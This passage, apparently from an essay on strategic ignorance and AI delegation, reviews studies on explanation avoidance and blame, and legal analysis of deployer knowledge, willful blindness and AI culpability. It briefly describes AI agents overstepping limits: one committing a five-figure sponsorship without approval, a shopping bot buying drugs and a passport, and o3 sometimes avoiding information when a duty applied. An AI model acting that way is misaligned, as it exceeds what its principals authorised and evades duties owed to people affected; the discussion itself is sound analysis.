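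Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1 only if the borrower repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation. According to Altiorem's summary of *Preference for explainable AI*, avoidance rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies an increase from about 45% to 54%. The effect faded when the explanations covered only financial matters or Chan hid the borrowers' race and sex. Laziness is therefore an unlikely reason for the increase, because lazy participants would avoid an explanation whether or not it was awkward.

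The increase is good evidence of strategic ignorance, because these participants declined information that might have obliged them to give up money. But about 45% avoided the explanation even when their pay didn't depend on the loan. If the other causes of avoidance were the same in both groups, the bonus accounts for about a sixth of the avoidance among participants who were offered it. Exley and Kessler's estimates of this share in the ordinary dictator game start at 14%, so involving an AI system doesn't seem to have made strategic ignorance unusually common.

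### Who gets the blame?

AI seems to be a poor choice for people who delegate to escape blame from others. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a bank employee who processed loans with a teammate. Some applicants were wrongly turned away, or a similar mistake occurred, and it was unclear which of the two was at fault. Across four studies, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a person. This was true even when they imagined being the employee themselves.

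Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own than the human, and therefore held the human responsible. The researchers did not preregister the study, and participants only imagined a mistake at a bank, which is easier than admitting to a real one. The employee in the scenarios also worked alongside the AI, rather than giving it a vague goal and leaving it to work alone.

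People also judge a selfish act more harshly when a machine does it for someone. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had Britons rate how appropriate it would be to divide £10 in various ways. They rated splits as less appropriate when a language model made them on a person's behalf than when the person did, though they thought the same split was best in both cases. This is only indirect evidence about blame, because they rated the split rather than the person who had delegated it.

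People may anticipate such reactions. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) let people hand their decisions in five two-player games to ChatGPT. They did so 38% of the time when the other player would know and 42% when the other player would not. The gap is small, but people had reason to hide the delegation, because players who knew they faced ChatGPT were less generous and less trusting, even though a real person would bear the consequences.

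### What does the deployer know?

Suppose the landlord has an AI agent manage his flats. The agent reads an email from a tenant complaining of headaches and another from the gas company offering a free inspection. It files both and lets the flat to someone else. The landlord is the agent's deployer, the person who put it to use, and he has read neither email.

If the landlord ran a company and an employee had read his emails, an American court would generally treat the company as knowing what they said. Whether the same should apply when software reads them is less clear. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Chopra and White on the difficulty of attributing knowledge to AI agents, and a proposal by Ayres and Balkin that courts judge the agents' actions by objective standards. A court could then ask what a reasonable landlord would have done about the emails, which is enough for negligence but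 not for an offence that requires actual knowledge.

If nothing an agent reads counts as its deployer's knowledge, a landlord can avoid knowing about any complaint by having software read them all. But a company would "know" every line of the millions of documents its agents process if everything they read counted. For a similar reason, some judges have refused to add together what different employees know. A court could compromise by counting only the facts that the agent's job required it to act on or pass on, which would include those in the emails about the boiler.

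The doctrine of willful blindness could apply to the landlord even if the law doesn't treat him as knowing what his agent knows. The Supreme Court's test requires that he believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. He meets both parts if he strongly suspects that the boiler leaks and tells the agent never to forward complaints about it, but neither if he suspects nothing and just never reads the agent's summaries.

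*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a way to measure willful blindness in companies. A firm counts as willfully blind if an easy search of its own records would almost certainly have revealed a fact and the firm deliberately didn't run it. In the paper's example, a compliance officer could easily search the company's transaction logs for a suspicious pattern. When a search is easy, it is easier to prove that the firm avoided it deliberately. But there can be thousands of easy searches that a firm has no reason to run, and a fact it could easily have found is only constructive knowledge unless somebody suspected it.

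A deployer who keeps no logs of what an agent does leaves no record to search. Switching off the logs is a deliberate act, not just a failure to ask, but it still isn't willful blindness if the landlord did it before he had any particular suspicion, perhaps to save money or protect his tenants' privacy. His legal position would be much worse if he switched them off the day after the first complaint. A deployer who never kept logs could still be negligent, since a reasonable person might not let an agent handle safety complaints without a record.

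Missing logs can also protect a deployer by making him hard to find. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that victims often can't connect a harmful agent to the person running it without records from the company that supplies the model. The paper proposes a technical method for tracing the agent to an account at that company. Knowing which model was involved isn't enough to identify the deployer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which network logs show that an intruding agent called itself a version of Claude, but not whom it was working for.

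Vague instructions may protect a user too. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and a speaking slot at Davos. The agent agrees to pay a five-figure sum to sponsor an event. Under the paper's proposed framework, the user is liable if he controlled or knowingly approved the means, and a general request would not count as approval. The companies behind the agent might be liable instead if they let it make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

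That seems fair to a user who is surprised by the bill. But it also gives a less innocent user a reason to state the goal but not the means, as the people with the dial could. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes tracing human fault through an AI system's behavior, notes that willful blindness can take the place of the missing knowledge. So a user who was nearly sure his agent would break the law, and turned off its approval requests to avoid seeing them, could count as having known.

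### Can an agent be strategically ignorant itself?

Strategic ignorance, by definition, requires a motive. One way to test for a motive in an AI model is to remove the supposed reason for not looking and see whether the model then looks. By that test, o3 sometimes had a motive, since it often looked once Tafveez removed the duty. This shows that the duty affected what o3 did, but not that o3 wanted anything or had a conscience to protect. The self-signalling model explains human ignorance by a wish to think well of oneself, and nothing in these experiments indicates that a language model has that wish.

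The law may not need an answer, because it already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use that analogy to argue that nothing in the basic principles of criminal law rules out punishing an AI system. Sarch is the philosopher who defends the restricted equal culpability thesis. He and Abbott claim only that a legal system could treat some AI systems as culpable, as it does companies, not that these systems are morally responsible.

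One of Abbott and Sarch's examples is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which software received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. The software bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. Abbott and Sarch don't find this case especially hard, because people had set up and funded the software. They are more interested in what they call "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something criminal and nobody can identify a person who is criminally at fault.

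Abbott and Sarch decide against punishing the machine in those cases, although doing so might deter the people who build and use such systems and would express society's condemnation. They argue that it would require radical changes to the law, could confuse people about what AI systems are, and might lead to demands that AI systems have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps wider civil liability.

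If the landlord had told his agent to keep complaints from him, the case would not be hard. A court could hold him responsible for that instruction without deciding whether the agent had its own motive.
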